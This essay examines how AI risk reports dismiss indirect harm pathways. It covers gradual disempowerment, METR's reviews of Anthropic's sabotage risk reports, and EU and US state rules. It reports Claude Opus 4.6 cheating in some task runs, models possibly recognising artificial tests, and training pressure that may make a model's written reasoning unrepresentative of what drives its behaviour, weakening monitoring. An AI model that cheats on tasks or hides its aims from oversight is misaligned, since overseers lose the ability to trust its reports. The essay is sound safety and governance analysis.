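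*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes such a pathway in detail. In this account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and people lose both their wages and their role in economic decisions. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which changes what they want and believe. Governments come to depend on AI instead of citizens, so they have less reason to listen to the public. Each change makes it harder for people to reverse the others. The pathway requires neither a hostile AI system nor any single breakthrough.

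Chin draws the economic part of this pathway as a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford to live. He concludes that most of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that in their accounts society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people who are losing jobs and influence would organise, vote, strike and demand new laws, and that these reactions could slow or reverse the process.

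This is a fair criticism, but Jedlička doesn't conclude that the danger is small. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, and compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail causes it to fail. If he is right, the slow, steady version of the danger is less likely, but there are other versions that could be sudden.

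Kulveit and colleagues also have a reply, because they argue that AI would weaken the resistance. Strikes work when employers need workers, for example. A small model shows how much this matters. Let *x* be the share of influence that people still have, *e* the fraction of it that they lose each year, and *c* the fraction of lost influence that they win back. If their ability to win it back stays constant, *x* settles at

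*c* ÷ (*c* + *e*).

With *c* at 10% and *e* at 11%, people keep about 48% of their influence. But if their ability to recover influence is proportional to what they still have, *x* settles at

1 − *e* ÷ *c*,

or at zero if *e* is larger than *c*. With the same 10% and 11%, people eventually lose everything. At an *e* of 5% they would keep half, so there is a threshold between the two cases, and a society could approach it without any obvious warning.

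The model is far too simple to predict anything, but it can help identify useful evidence. Researchers could track the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that depends on their wages. They could also measure how often voters, courts or customers get an automated decision reversed, and how long it takes. The most useful evidence would come from industries where AI has already replaced most workers. If people there can still change how companies and governments treat them, *c* is probably not falling as *x* rises, and assessors would have reason to lower the estimate.

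Ten years of steady wages would be weaker evidence, because they would show only that *e* had been low so far, and the concern is that it will rise as AI improves. Nobody has the data for a convincing upper limit yet, which may be why Kulveit and colleagues ask for more research and data collection.

### What could show that such a pathway is minor

A scenario can easily show that a pathway is possible, but to show that the pathway is minor, the scenario has to be worse than anything likely to happen and include people's reactions. The investment banks' tests in 2007 assumed record falls in house prices but left out what lenders would do when they became frightened.

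Analysts can find missing reactions by drawing a causal map, in which arrows show what affects what. Kemp and colleagues drew one for climate change and marked which links amplify harm and which reduce it. These maps usually don't show how large each effect is, so they are better for challenging a dismissal than for supporting one.

There is a useful exception. If every route on the map goes through the same event, the analyst can set a limit on the outcome without understanding anything that comes before it:

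P(outcome) ≤ P(event) × P(outcome given event).

Suppose that climate change could cause extinction only through a large nuclear war. If such a war had a 10% chance of happening this century from all causes, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone if it happened, the indirect risk from climate change could not exceed 1 in 10,000. Feedback and multiple chains leading to the war would not raise this limit, because the 10% already includes them. Critics would have to dispute one of the two numbers or find a route to extinction that avoids the war. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to dismiss because there is no obvious single event that every route must pass through.

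Historical analogy is the most intuitive support for dismissing a pathway, and it did the most harm in 2007. The internet bubble seemed like a good precedent because its losses were similar in size to those from falling house prices. A better test would have been whether those bearing the losses had borrowed heavily and could face a run. For slow AI risks, states that live on oil revenue may be a more relevant precedent than earlier waves of automation, since their governments also depend less on citizens' work and taxes. This analogy is imperfect too, because those governments still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

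Where a link has no other evidence, analysts have to rely on expert judgement. Halstead is right that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree, but the members of a panel can all miss the same thing, as the IMF's staff did. Organisers would learn more by asking bankers, historians and climate scientists separately about the links each knows best, including how strongly people would react, and publishing the whole range of answers. If their estimates of *r* range from 0.5 to 0.95, the analyst has no basis for calling the pathway minor, however small the first loss.

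## How reviewers find unsupported assumptions

Engineers and regulators have often learned that a pathway was wrongly dismissed only after a fire, a flood or a financial panic. Reviewers try to find such errors earlier by asking what each step of the argument assumes. The Lewis committee reviewed the Reactor Safety Study this way three years after it was published. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments this way since 2025, partly while the company was still revising its text.

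METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025 and its successor, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Both times it agreed that the risk was very low but found steps in the argument for which Anthropic had given little or no support.

### Splitting an argument into claims

Readers can find a long report persuasive even when one of its steps is unsupported. To prevent this, METR breaks the report's argument into separate claims. For the pilot, METR listed 16: three conclusions, three general claims about the model, one claim for each of the nine pathways, and the claim that low risk on all nine means low risk overall. Authors often leave that last kind of claim unstated.

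METR then rates each claim on adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. Adequacy of information depends on whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is overconfident. Agreement depends on whether the claim has strong support, in the report or from other sources.

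A reviewer's ratings of the information, the reasoning and the claim itself can differ. For example, the dam's owner might write that a grid failure is harmless because the generator is reliable. The information is inadequate if the owner doesn't say how many times engineers tested the generator. The reasoning is weak if the engineers ran every test on a dry day. A reviewer might still agree with the claim after visiting the dam and seeing that the generator now stands on high ground.

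METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change that conclusion. METR then questions the developer privately, reads the revised text and reviews it again.

| Text under review | Minor issues | Significant issues |
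|---|---|---|
| Pilot, earlier draft | 17 | 6 |
| Pilot, final version | 9 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 report, 11 February | 15 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 report, 3 March | 9 | 6 |

METR reported the pilot's totals. For Opus 4.6, it reported only that the revisions removed six minor and two significant issues, so the totals come from counting the issues in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and its updated version. METR found no critical issues in any of the texts whose reviews it published. The pilot's totals understate how many issues Anthropic fixed, because some of the final 12 were new.

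Anthropic received METR's draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February and returned a revised report six days later. Six days is enough time to rewrite a paragraph but rarely enough to run a new experiment. Most of the issues that disappeared involved unclear or missing reasoning, while most of the significant issues that remained involved evidence Anthropic didn't have.

METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February text, because that review covers the report as METR originally received it. This is good advice, because the original report shows how many weak steps get past Anthropic's own staff. If nobody outside reviews the next report, that matters more than how well Anthropic responds to criticism, which the revised report shows.

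### Private evidence and the assurance checklist

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and samples of its test data. In 2026, METR asked more than two dozen further questions.

Some of these were about gaps in coverage. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks it trains Claude on, for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. This would matter a lot if those were the most worrying ones, but a basic check by Anthropic's staff suggested that they were no worse than the rest. Based on this and other details, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

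Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models on one test of sabotage ability. In another answer, it told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

Reviewers have to make assumptions about any system they can't fully inspect. METR listed its assumptions in an assurance checklist of ten statements that it expected its assessment of the pilot to depend on. It asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain its answer briefly. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

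One statement was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities METR was trying to assess. A second was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests, and a third was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance anyone had seen inside the company. The fourth was a catch-all, that Anthropic had not withheld anything else researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. It works like the residual term in a list of pathways, since it covers whatever METR didn't think to ask about.

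The checklist is useful because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without writing anything false, but it can't truthfully confirm a statement that contradicts the fact. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that its policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risk.

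METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person did not substantially contradict Anthropic. One interview with that result shows with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of such employees would have substantially contradicted Anthropic, according to the formula behind the rule of three.

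METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Readers therefore know what METR asked but, with one exception, not how Anthropic replied.

### A training effect called negligible

The exception concerns the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 can write out before it acts. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on this text to detect harmful intentions, but the text is good evidence only if it reflects what determines the model's behaviour. If Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing objectionable reasoning, the model might have learned to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving better.

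Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic attributes the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions, and says it moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

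Anthropic's first answer was a dismissal, which the people who gave it apparently believed but nobody had checked. METR exposed the problem by asking how large the effect was. Anyone could have asked this, but getting an answer required access to the company.

The corrected wording, "may not have been negligible", doesn't give a size either. But the correction affected the rest of the case, because Anthropic had argued that if Opus 4 had a deceptive motive, signs of it would almost certainly have appeared somewhere in its reasoning or behaviour. METR considered this overconfident, partly because of the training pressure, and listed the objection as one of the three significant issues in its final review.

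### Dismissals without reasons

METR's review of the February text includes two single-sentence dismissals by Anthropic. One is in the pathway about sabotage of government decisions, where Anthropic considered harmful tendencies that appear only in certain situations and can spread from one running copy of a model to others. Anthropic conceded "some residual risk" but wrote that the likelihood and effectiveness of such tendencies "both appear very limited". METR replied that Anthropic had not spelled out its reasoning and that the statement was not obviously true.

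The sentence makes two claims that need different evidence. Long experience with many copies working together could show that such tendencies rarely arise. To show that they would have little effect, Anthropic would need to know what happens after one starts to spread. Readers can't tell from the word "appear" whether Anthropic had either kind of evidence or only an impression.

Spread also involves feedback, like the forced sales that enlarged banks' losses in 2007. Original cases can be rare and still each affect many other copies, so evidence that they are rare can't support the claim about effectiveness.

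The other dismissal is Anthropic's claim that it would be hard for subtly altered training data to outweigh ordinary training on clean data. METR again objected that the reasoning was missing. Anthropic had already used the same sentence in the 2025 pilot, without saying how much clean data would be enough. In its final review of the pilot, METR criticised a different part of the same pathway but didn't mention this sentence. A reviewer can miss a gap in an argument the first time, and the gap remains when the developer reuses the argument.

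METR removed both objections after Anthropic revised the text, but did not record whether Anthropic had added its reasons, softened the claims or deleted them. This matters because deleting an unsupported dismissal improves the argument but provides no evidence about how large the risk is.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had in effect dismissed a pathway through its choice of scope. Anthropic argued that if harmful information spread through hundreds of copies, some human operator would probably come across it. METR accepted this for copies inside the company but not for those outside. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, so the possibility of a problem starting outside and spreading inward "seems assumed away without being reasoned about".

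In the same passage, METR asked Anthropic to separate two claims it had combined: that someone would catch a large spread, and that a spread nobody caught would not be catastrophic. Each claim can make up for a failure of the other only if it has its own evidence, so readers need to know how much the argument depends on each.

### How hard the harmful act would be

Anthropic's general evidence in the pilot was less reassuring about simple harmful acts than about complex ones, so its case on each pathway depends partly on its complexity ratings.

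METR found that Anthropic had not explained how it arrived at its complexity ratings, mainly those for targeted sabotage of safety research, which it rated highly complex, and for corrupting training data, which it rated moderately complex. METR graded this as a significant issue because the low estimates for both pathways might depend on the ratings.

Anthropic had argued that its researchers already work hard to prevent bugs from leading them to false conclusions, and that they avoid relying too much on any one experiment. But METR wanted to know what steps sabotage would require, which depends on the precautions in place. METR thought current systems could conceivably carry out sabotage if a company took no precautions.

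A complexity rating therefore partly measures the company's own defences. Anthropic also listed monitoring and other safeguards as separate reasons for low risk. An author who counts both the difficulty of an act and the safeguards against it may count some defences twice.

METR also objected to one of the signs Anthropic used to judge Opus 4's limits. Anthropic had noted that the model was easy to trick with malicious instructions and suggested that this helped show how complex a plan it could carry out. METR considered this "barely any evidence", because a system that is easy to trick can still be good at complicated work.

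The same gap reappeared in 2026. Anthropic had not clearly said which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a form that a test could disprove, and METR graded this as a significant issue. Anthropic's revision resolved it, but in its updated review METR still criticises Anthropic for lacking testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete and for relying mainly on a small staff survey instead.

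### One assessment behind three pathways

METR's main disagreement in 2026 was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and other checks for whether the model has dangerous aims of its own. Anthropic relied on it for three of the eight pathways: deliberately poor safety research, corrupted training data and sabotage of government decisions. In the pilot, Anthropic had rated the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a "strong" source of reassurance for only these three pathways.

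METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough to be relied on so heavily. Many of the tests use invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a scenario as artificial may behave differently in real use. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests or how this affected its behaviour.

METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and detection methods for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

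METR reasons that if a second search finds problems the first one missed, there are probably others that both missed, and some of those could be more serious. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate fish populations. METR does not treat cheating on a programming task, which is far less serious than planning a catastrophe, as strong evidence of dangerous aims.

Anthropic had also never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model has no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, Anthropic could accept almost any finding as consistent with the claim. METR graded this as a minor issue. That seems lenient, because a reader can't judge a test without knowing what result would count as failure.

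The revision did not change METR's ratings on these points. METR "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about the three pathways and was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025), who led the work on the pilot, explains why Anthropic's arguments overlap so much. The team originally hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model would be unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not want to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried.

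None of the three arguments was strong enough alone. Models could already carry out simple sabotage if nobody was watching, the tests could not rule out rare lapses, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need. Anthropic therefore combined partial evidence of each kind for each pathway. This is more honest than claiming any one argument is sufficient. But the arguments were meant to be alternatives, and now that they are combined, a weakness in the alignment assessment affects several pathways at once.

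Tracing the evidence for each pathway also helped the authors find weak points that pathways had in common. Bowman mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that two or three pathways turned out to depend on.

### What is hard to see claim by claim

Anthropic stated in its pilot report that its assessment depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. METR noticed that the 2026 report left this assumption out, although the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the assumption were false. METR graded the omission as a significant issue, and the March text still left the assumption out.

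But none of the 23 issues METR raised about the February text mentions leaks, the pathway Anthropic had dropped since the pilot. METR gave its best ratings to the claim that low risk on the remaining eight pathways means low sabotage risk overall. METR may have considered leaks unimportant, but if so, it didn't give its reasons either.

A reviewer who rates claims one at a time can easily catch a bad claim but not a pathway that the author left out. Finding omitted pathways takes a separate step, such as comparing the author's list of pathways with last year's or writing a new list before reading the author's.

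### Review from inside the company

Anthropic also had its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team review the pilot. According to Bowman and colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. The team had access to all the information the authors had. Bowman said the team checked the facts, independently analysed many of the results and wrote what was essentially a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

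Unlike METR, internal reviewers don't have to guess which documents to request, and they can ask the engineer who runs a monitor whether it works as described. Anthropic also let its technical staff read the passages it had redacted from the public version, so many people could notice a false statement. Bowman said outside review was harder to set up, and that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and how Anthropic should answer.

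The obvious weakness of an internal review is that the reviewers work for the company whose product they are judging. METR's review was also less independent because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review near the start of its work. The draft probably saved time and pointed METR towards real problems, but any agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than if they had been done separately.

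Bowman and colleagues accepted most of what both sets of reviewers said. They thought they could have settled some of the remaining disagreements with more time, but decided to publish without waiting for consensus.

### The limits of METR's independence

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement and Anthropic read its reviews before publication. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic requested no changes. In 2026 Anthropic also had the right to veto publication but did not use it. METR's only change that year was to reword its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

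A favourable review can still be useful evidence when the developer can veto publication. Suppose a reviewer would endorse a sound report 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the report is sound. Vetoing unfavourable reviews doesn't change this ratio, because the developer would publish the favourable ones anyway.

Readers lose more when no review appears, because they can't tell whether the developer blocked one or never asked for one. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report.

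A veto would do more harm if a developer could secretly hire several reviewers and publish only the best result. With three independent reviewers, the chance of at least one endorsement is

sound report: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%;

unsound report: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

An endorsement is now only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound report as for an unsound one. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. More realistically, a reviewer might soften its criticism to avoid a veto or keep its access next year, which would also make endorsements of unsound reports more common.

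METR also had to trust much of what Anthropic told it, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. The estimate matters because part of the case for low risk was that Opus 4 resembled earlier models whose behaviour Anthropic already knew. Anthropic redacted the estimate from the public report, so readers who accept this part of the case are relying on METR, which could not directly verify the estimate.

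Some of the answers also remain private. In its review of the February text, METR marked three issues as fully resolved by information Anthropic had given it in correspondence. Anthropic added that information to the March text for only one of them, so readers can't judge for themselves whether the other two were resolved.

METR agreed with some conclusions that it thought Anthropic had not fully supported, and this is the hardest limit to interpret. In March, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" but found significant issues with the reasoning behind it. In May, METR was more critical on automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

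These verdicts are consistent, because METR can base its agreement on evidence that isn't in the report. METR says it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Nobody had this evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after the launch, so METR's review came too late to affect that decision. The pilot report had a longer delay, appearing about five months after Opus 4.

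On METR's grading scale, an issue is critical only if it threatens the report's main conclusion. If METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion, it will probably grade even an entirely unsupported claim as no worse than significant. The absence of critical issues therefore shows that METR believed the conclusion, but not that Anthropic had shown it to be true.

An outside organisation can avoid some of these problems by building its own case. METR did this in its pilot assessment of AI agents at four companies, and stated that, except where noted, it held no redacted information important to its conclusions. It could choose its own questions but still needed the companies to take part. Anthropic's August 2026 report had received less scrutiny when it appeared. According to thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

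### Questions for a reader without private access

METR needed inside information to discover the training pressure, but not to notice that "very limited" came without a reason or that three pathways relied on the same assessment. Anyone with the public report can ask:

- When the author calls something "negligible", "unlikely" or "very limited", does a reason follow, and is it a reason for that particular claim?
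- What result would have made the author choose a higher rating?
- If one piece of evidence turned out to be worthless, which pathways would lose their main support?
- Which pathways and assumptions were in the previous edition but are missing from this one?
- Did the evidence exist when the developer decided to release the system?
- If an outside reviewer agreed, was it because of the report or because of something else the reviewer knew, and who could have stopped it from publishing?

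A reader can answer the question about worthless evidence for the pilot in a few minutes, because Anthropic published a table of the factors that reduced the risk from each pathway. It rated the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a moderate or strong factor for all nine. Without that factor, eight pathways still have at least one other rated moderate or strong, but leaks have only monitoring, which Anthropic rated as weak. Leaks therefore depended most on a single kind of evidence, and a reader could have worked this out months before Anthropic published a list that omitted them.

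## What laws and company policies require reports to show

An objection to a risk report that calls a pathway "negligible" without explaining why carries more weight if the developer had a duty to explain. The European Union and three American states now regulate how the largest AI developers assess catastrophic risk, and the developers also have their own policies. These laws and policies differ in whether they require a developer to list pathways, justify in writing the ones it leaves out, show its evidence to anyone, and let an outsider check it.

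To test what each law and policy requires, suppose a report on a new model says, "The risk that this model will corrupt its successors' training data is negligible", without giving a reason or source. The pathway is indirect because a later model would have to learn harmful tendencies from the data, escape its developer's control and then cause a disaster. The European and American rules all cover loss of control, so the developer couldn't easily argue that the pathway is out of scope.

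### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. A company can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how it complies. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

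Of these rules, the Code comes closest to requiring a list of pathways. A developer first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and works out which are systemic. It must always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, it then writes scenarios and models how the harm could come about. The Code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways".

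A developer can't exclude a risk just because it is indirect. The Code tells developers to consider, among other characteristics, whether a risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.

The developer next estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, though a word such as "moderate" is enough. It must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so it can't approve many small risks individually without considering their total. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. Anthropic has already raised one of its February ratings in hindsight, which would be a reason for a wider margin.

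In a model report, the developer must give "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include the results of the developer's risk modelling, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

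If the invented sentence were all the developer wrote about loss of control, the developer would clearly breach the Code. A breach is less certain if the sentence sits among fifty careful pages on other ways of losing control. The Code requires a justification for each risk, not each pathway, and lets developers choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so the developer could argue that it had justified its conclusion about loss of control as a whole. But it must also keep track of the key decisions in its assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An official who noticed the sentence could therefore ask how the developer reached it.

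The Code contains one real screening rule. A developer can skip some duties, including outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin or an increase that adds no material risk), and no known difference between the two models suggests a material increase in risk. The developer must justify in its report its claim that the model meets these conditions. The rule resembles the American screening criteria for nuclear hazards, but it applies to whole models rather than individual hazards.

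The Code is weaker on changes between reports. When a developer updates its report on a model, it must include a log of what changed and why. A report on a new model doesn't need such a log, so a developer could drop a pathway between one model and the next, as Anthropic did with leaks, without having to log the change.

The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. Only national security law can justify redacting it. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

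Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. These evaluators could measure whether the model can corrupt training data unnoticed, but the Code doesn't require them to judge whether the result justifies the conclusion "negligible". The Code also limits how long a developer can delay publication by evaluators who study a model after its release, in most cases to 30 business days.

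The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the law underlying the voluntary Code of Practice, since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to breaches of the Act, so a company that breaks the Code hasn't necessarily broken the law. The Commission also says that following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

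The Commission also needs enough people to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that its existing specialists were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. Under those conditions, reviewers could easily miss one unsupported sentence in a long report.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois require much less about individual pathways:

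| Rules | Must developers list pathways? | Must they justify each exclusion in writing? | Who sees the evidence? | Who checks from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, for each systemic risk | Not clearly | The AI Office, with a summary for the public | Evaluators who test the model, and the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | The public and the state get summaries | Nobody has to |
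| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | The public and the state get summaries | Nobody has to |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | The public gets summaries | An annual auditor, from 2028 |

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, reporting on each new model before releasing it, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, and reporting serious incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach".

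New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely follows California's. New York's wording is slightly stricter. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" matters such as industry standards, whereas a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" them, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters.

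New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California uses nearly the same definition.

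Legislators have therefore excluded several kinds of indirect pathway. The law does not cover gradual disempowerment, because it involves no single incident. If a model gives a power company bad maintenance advice, human engineers follow it, and a storm then blacks out a city, the law does not cover that either, because the model has done none of the listed things. The developer would not have had to assess the risk, even though many people could die in the blackout.

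The law's duties on catastrophic risk apply only to risks that are "foreseeable and material", so a developer that judges a pathway negligible has also judged that those duties don't apply to it. The developer makes that judgment itself and doesn't have to send anyone its reasons.

The invented sentence would probably be legal in both states. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and a summary can be one sentence. The pathway also arises inside the company, where the model would help train its successors. New York requires developers to send a state office a separate summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but that summary is confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

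The developer's main legal danger is violating the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which California also has. The attorney general would have to show that "negligible" was false or misleading, which is hard when the developer has neither given the word a numerical value nor published its reasoning. A true dismissal could not break the law, even if the developer had no evidence for it.

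A developer also has a defence if it made its statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A court might well find it unreasonable to publish a claim that nobody had checked, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure.

New York's law requires developers to give more explanation for redacting text than for leaving out a pathway. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. If it materially changes its safety framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. Legislators could have added a clause requiring developers to justify excluded pathways too. The state office that administers the law can make rules, so it may be able to require some of this justification.

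Under the RAISE Act, New York can seek only modest penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The penalties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Illinois is the only American state whose law requires an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later.

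Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* says the auditor's job is to verify that the developer follows its own safety framework. If the developer promises in its framework to give evidence for every excluded pathway, the invented sentence breaks that promise, and the auditor should report it. If the developer promises only to "consider a range of pathways", it passes. New York likewise penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Because both laws make ambitious promises risky, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

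### Company policies

The policy a developer publishes voluntarily may not be the framework it has to follow by law. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complaining that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, states may be unable to enforce a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the invented sentence is about internal use, which the compliance framework doesn't bind.

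Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing risk reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has sections on what the reports should cover, what the company may redact and how external review works. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 and gives its exact wording less attention than usual for that reason. Anthropic revised the text of its February report after METR objected to two similar dismissals in it.

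According to GovAI, version 3.0 requires an independent third party to review a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the report is "significantly redacted". The redaction condition makes sense, since the review substitutes for public scrutiny of what Anthropic has blacked out. But a report full of unsupported sentences wouldn't trigger a review, because those sentences have nothing in them to redact.

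Anthropic says that version 3.2, from April 2026, also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust doesn't have to wait for redactions, so it could send the invented sentence to a reviewer just because it found the sentence unconvincing. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to existing risk.

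The most useful change came outside the policy, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six-member team has company computers and office space, and that Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with them except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

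This largely fixes the problem with Anthropic's veto over METR's earlier reviews, though SecureBio still needs the company's approval to publish. METR would probably notice the invented sentence and could question the people responsible for it. But the access depends on an agreement Anthropic chose to make, and the company would have broken no rule by writing the sentence.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start by deciding which abilities are dangerous enough to track. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 with the EU Code.

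OpenAI's version includes written criteria for which risks to track, which is rare in this field. A risk must be new and measurable, it must have a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and that harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria let OpenAI explain why it tracks biological weapons, but the last one excludes slow harms until they are beyond repair, when it is too late to start tracking them.

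When an OpenAI model reaches a high level of a tracked ability, staff write an internal report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each. An internal advisory group reviews the report, and the company's leaders decide. The invented sentence might not meet the group's standards, but the public would not necessarily find out.

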